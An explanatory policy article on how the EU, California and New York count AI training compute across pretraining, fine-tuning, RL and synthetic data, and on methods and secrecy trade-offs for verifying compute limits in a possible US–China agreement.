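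A model's total training compute can keep growing after its release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model. Developers therefore have to keep tracking that total, and a later RL run could take the model over the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's legal duties only if

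C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig the compute used to train the original model. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. Even then, its documentation duties cover only the modification.

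Almost no fine-tuning comes close to this limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute used to pretrain it. Olmo 3's RL used roughly 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a seventieth of the limit for a model of its size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule can also miss modifications that change a model a great deal. RL greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematical ability with an estimated fifth of its base model's pretraining compute, so another company could have made the same modification without reaching the one-third limit.

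### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law does not mention synthetic data or experiments.

Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A large RL update could therefore require a new report, but it is up to the developer to explain in its framework which modifications are substantial. Developers do not have to disclose a model's FLOP.

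The 10²⁶ threshold leaves out many leading models. If Anthropic counted compute the way California's law does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under that law, although some could exceed the EU's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, so a small student model could fall under the law because of its teacher. The threshold clause did not list which training phases to count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Its start date is 1 January 2027.

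| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning | RL | Synthetic data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Do not count |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts, apparently with rollouts | Counts unless public | Mostly do not count |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts | Not stated | Not stated |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶, plus a cost test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

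### Developers measure their own compute

In all four cases, the developer works out whether its model is over the threshold. In the EU, it has to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check such figures. This makes it easy for a law to cover phases that outsiders cannot see. For example, the EU can count a fine-tuning job on one server because the developer has a record of it, but a regulator with a power meter would probably never notice it.

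Measuring compute at the chips would not directly produce the legal figure. A meter would count evaluations, abandoned experiments, and the repeat calculations that a training program does to save memory, all of which the EU leaves out. Inspectors would need the developer's records to know what to subtract.

California may move towards definitions that outsiders can check. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered.

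### Do thresholds miss capability gained after pretraining?

Epoch AI and co-writers from Google DeepMind argue that adding up FLOP from different phases hides how much each one contributes. They compare GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with little extra compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test. They think spending that extra compute on more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered.

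A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 9 × 10²³ for RL would use 9.9 × 10²⁴ in total, just below the EU threshold, even if the RL improved the model as much as it improved o1. A total that includes RL can still understate its effect, because a FLOP of RL can add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Regulators could give RL more weight, but nobody knows the right weights, and they probably depend on how good the base model is.

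Distillation widens the mismatch between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute, equivalent to about a quarter of that used for pretraining in the case of Microsoft's phi-4. Training compute also doesn't account for tools such as web search and coding software, which can make a finished model much more capable.

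Caputo worries that laws built around pretraining depend on a particular kind of AI industry. While progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could follow a few rich companies by tracking chips and energy. He uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If progress beyond it came from other methods, more companies could catch up, and regulators would have more developers and sources of risk to follow.

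Later evidence has weakened part of this argument. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when reports suggested that pretraining was reaching its limits, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. He did say that existing laws would remain useful if larger pretraining runs kept driving progress. His point about other sources of capability has more support, since OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 despite weaker pretraining.

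### Better counting rules

Caputo doubted that the Act's phrase about cumulative compute could cover reasoning models without stretching it "quite far". The Commission answered this objection in the EU guidelines, published six months after his paper, by choosing a broad reading that counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) go further in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposing that developers count all the compute a project uses, including compute used to prepare datasets, train teacher models and develop versions that are later abandoned. Work done only to reduce risks to society would be exempt, as would resources that others have made freely available. Developers would submit itemised reports that auditors could check, and regulators would update the rules regularly.

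DeepSeek said that DeepSeek-V3 had cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned by distillation. The EU's rules would also leave R1's training out of V3's compute total.

Counting all the development stages of the Olmo 3 family, except data generation, gives 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as counting only the final runs. Casper and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, because one can be high while the other is low. Data written by people, for example, is expensive but takes no compute, whereas models can generate data cheaply but use a lot of compute.

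A broader count would be easier to verify in one respect, because an inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate an upper limit on its total compute without separating the phases. Dividing that total among models is harder, since one experiment may help several of them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. Epoch AI raises the option of setting rules for whole companies instead of individual models, which would remove the need to divide the total.

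Epoch AI suggests using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny and then testing those models directly, because even a perfect account of compute would not show what a model can do. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability regardless of which training phase produced it.

### Six ways to verify an agreement

Two countries that distrust each other are unlikely to accept self-reported figures. Baker and colleagues divide checking these figures into two parts. Inspectors must first confirm that the work a country declares is genuine and follows the rules. They must then confirm that nothing is missing, by accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

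Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed. They do not rate the layers by phase, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works and how the phases use chips.

| Layer | What it would provide | Phases it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Trustworthy records of what each chip ran | All, on chips that have the features |
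| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with declared work | Pretraining and other large training jobs; RL, if the taps cover both trainer and generator |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-running samples of declared work | Pretraining best; small jobs mainly as part of a total |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | All, if someone who knows about the job comes forward |
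| Interviews | Statements from staff that inspectors can compare | All, if inspectors ask the right people |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | All, but with uncertain coverage |

Only the layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, could reach every phase soon. They need little new technology, and someone who worked on a secret fine-tuning project could describe it even if no sensor had detected it. But they may fail if few people know about a violation and all of them are loyal. A small fine-tuning team could probably keep a secret more easily than the much larger staff behind a frontier pretraining run.

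Chip-level records would be the most complete, but they are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most important for treaties are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and it would take about 4 more years before enough chips had them. Such a meter would count operations from pretraining, RL and inference together, so inspectors would need other information to tell them apart.

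The proposal by Baker and colleagues covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which protects small companies and researchers from intrusive monitoring. This limit also excludes most fine-tuning jobs and experiments, unless inspectors treat many small jobs as one project.

### Accounting for unused chip time

Scher and Thiergart consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run, and confirming that a country has tested the model it claims to have tested. They focus on pretraining and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

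For the second goal, they suggest compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that too little unverified time remains for a violation:

H × 3,600 × s < C_limit

where H is the number of unverified chip-hours, s the FLOP per second that each chip delivers, and C_limit the size of the smallest forbidden run.

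Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each delivering 400 trillion FLOP per second. Over a year they supply 876 million chip-hours. The table shows what share of those chip-hours, if left unverified, would be enough for different jobs.

| Job | Chip-hours | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 7.9% |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | 26 million | 3.0% |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 694,000 | 0.08% |
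| RL for Olmo 3's reasoning model | 95,900 | 0.011% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on one server for 5 hours | 40 | 0.000005% |

To rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to verify a little over 92% of the site's chip time, which seems possible. To rule out an RL run like Olmo 3's, they would have to verify almost 99.99%. This method could not realistically rule out one small fine-tuning job. It would become more useful for RL if RL runs keep growing, because larger runs are easier to rule out.

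Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. They think one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. The processor could check jobs in any phase of training, whereas their network limits would mostly obstruct pretraining.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement led by the US and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Tracking chips could help enforce the limits on training. The research restrictions would extend to experiments far too small to recognise from their compute, so enforcing them would have to rely mainly on information from people and documents.

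*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) proposes turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The claim determines which phases matter. Checking that no run exceeded a certain size mostly concerns pretraining, while checking that a model passed a safety test before release concerns the finished model, however its developer made it.

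### Does verification expose too many secrets?

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers a hypothetical agreement in which the US and China declare every training run above a certain size. It argues that each check that gives more assurance about a declaration may also reveal valuable information. Inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its military.

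Better technology does not necessarily help, because AI that detects forbidden training in a set of records could also infer a company's research schedule from them. Governments also have to consider what rivals might learn from stored records using future systems. Withholding details protects secrets, but domestic opponents of the agreement can use the doubts this leaves to demand more inspections.

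The article cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as a precedent. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, but the US wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cover large pretraining runs, which inspectors can check with less intrusion, and leave out fine-tuning and much of RL.

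Inspectors could protect sensitive data by collecting less of it. Baker and colleagues want automated systems to analyse this data confidentially, so that inspectors learn only whether a country followed the rules. The War on the Rocks article has a similar requirement called "filterability", which means the inspected country must be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. It is still unknown whether this could work against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart's network limits avoid part of the problem because inspectors do not need to see any code.

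Another reply is that some of the information is not very secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the countries. This is plausible for industry-wide figures on training compute, but less so for a particular site's detailed records, which inspectors would need to identify RL or fine-tuning.

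Secrecy also matters less if both countries benefit from the agreement. The article assumes that neither wants to be surprised by the other's progress. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to declare its training runs, even if inspections protected its secrets well.

### US–China talks by November 2026

The US and China were discussing AI safety in November 2026 but had not agreed on any arrangement for verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes government talks on AI as one of the main results of the May summit in Beijing, but warns that competition between the countries makes the talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification.

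Pressure for an agreement grew over the summer. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. After another summit in September, Axios reported that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

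Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also claimed, according to Voice of America, that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, which would not have limited any phase of training.
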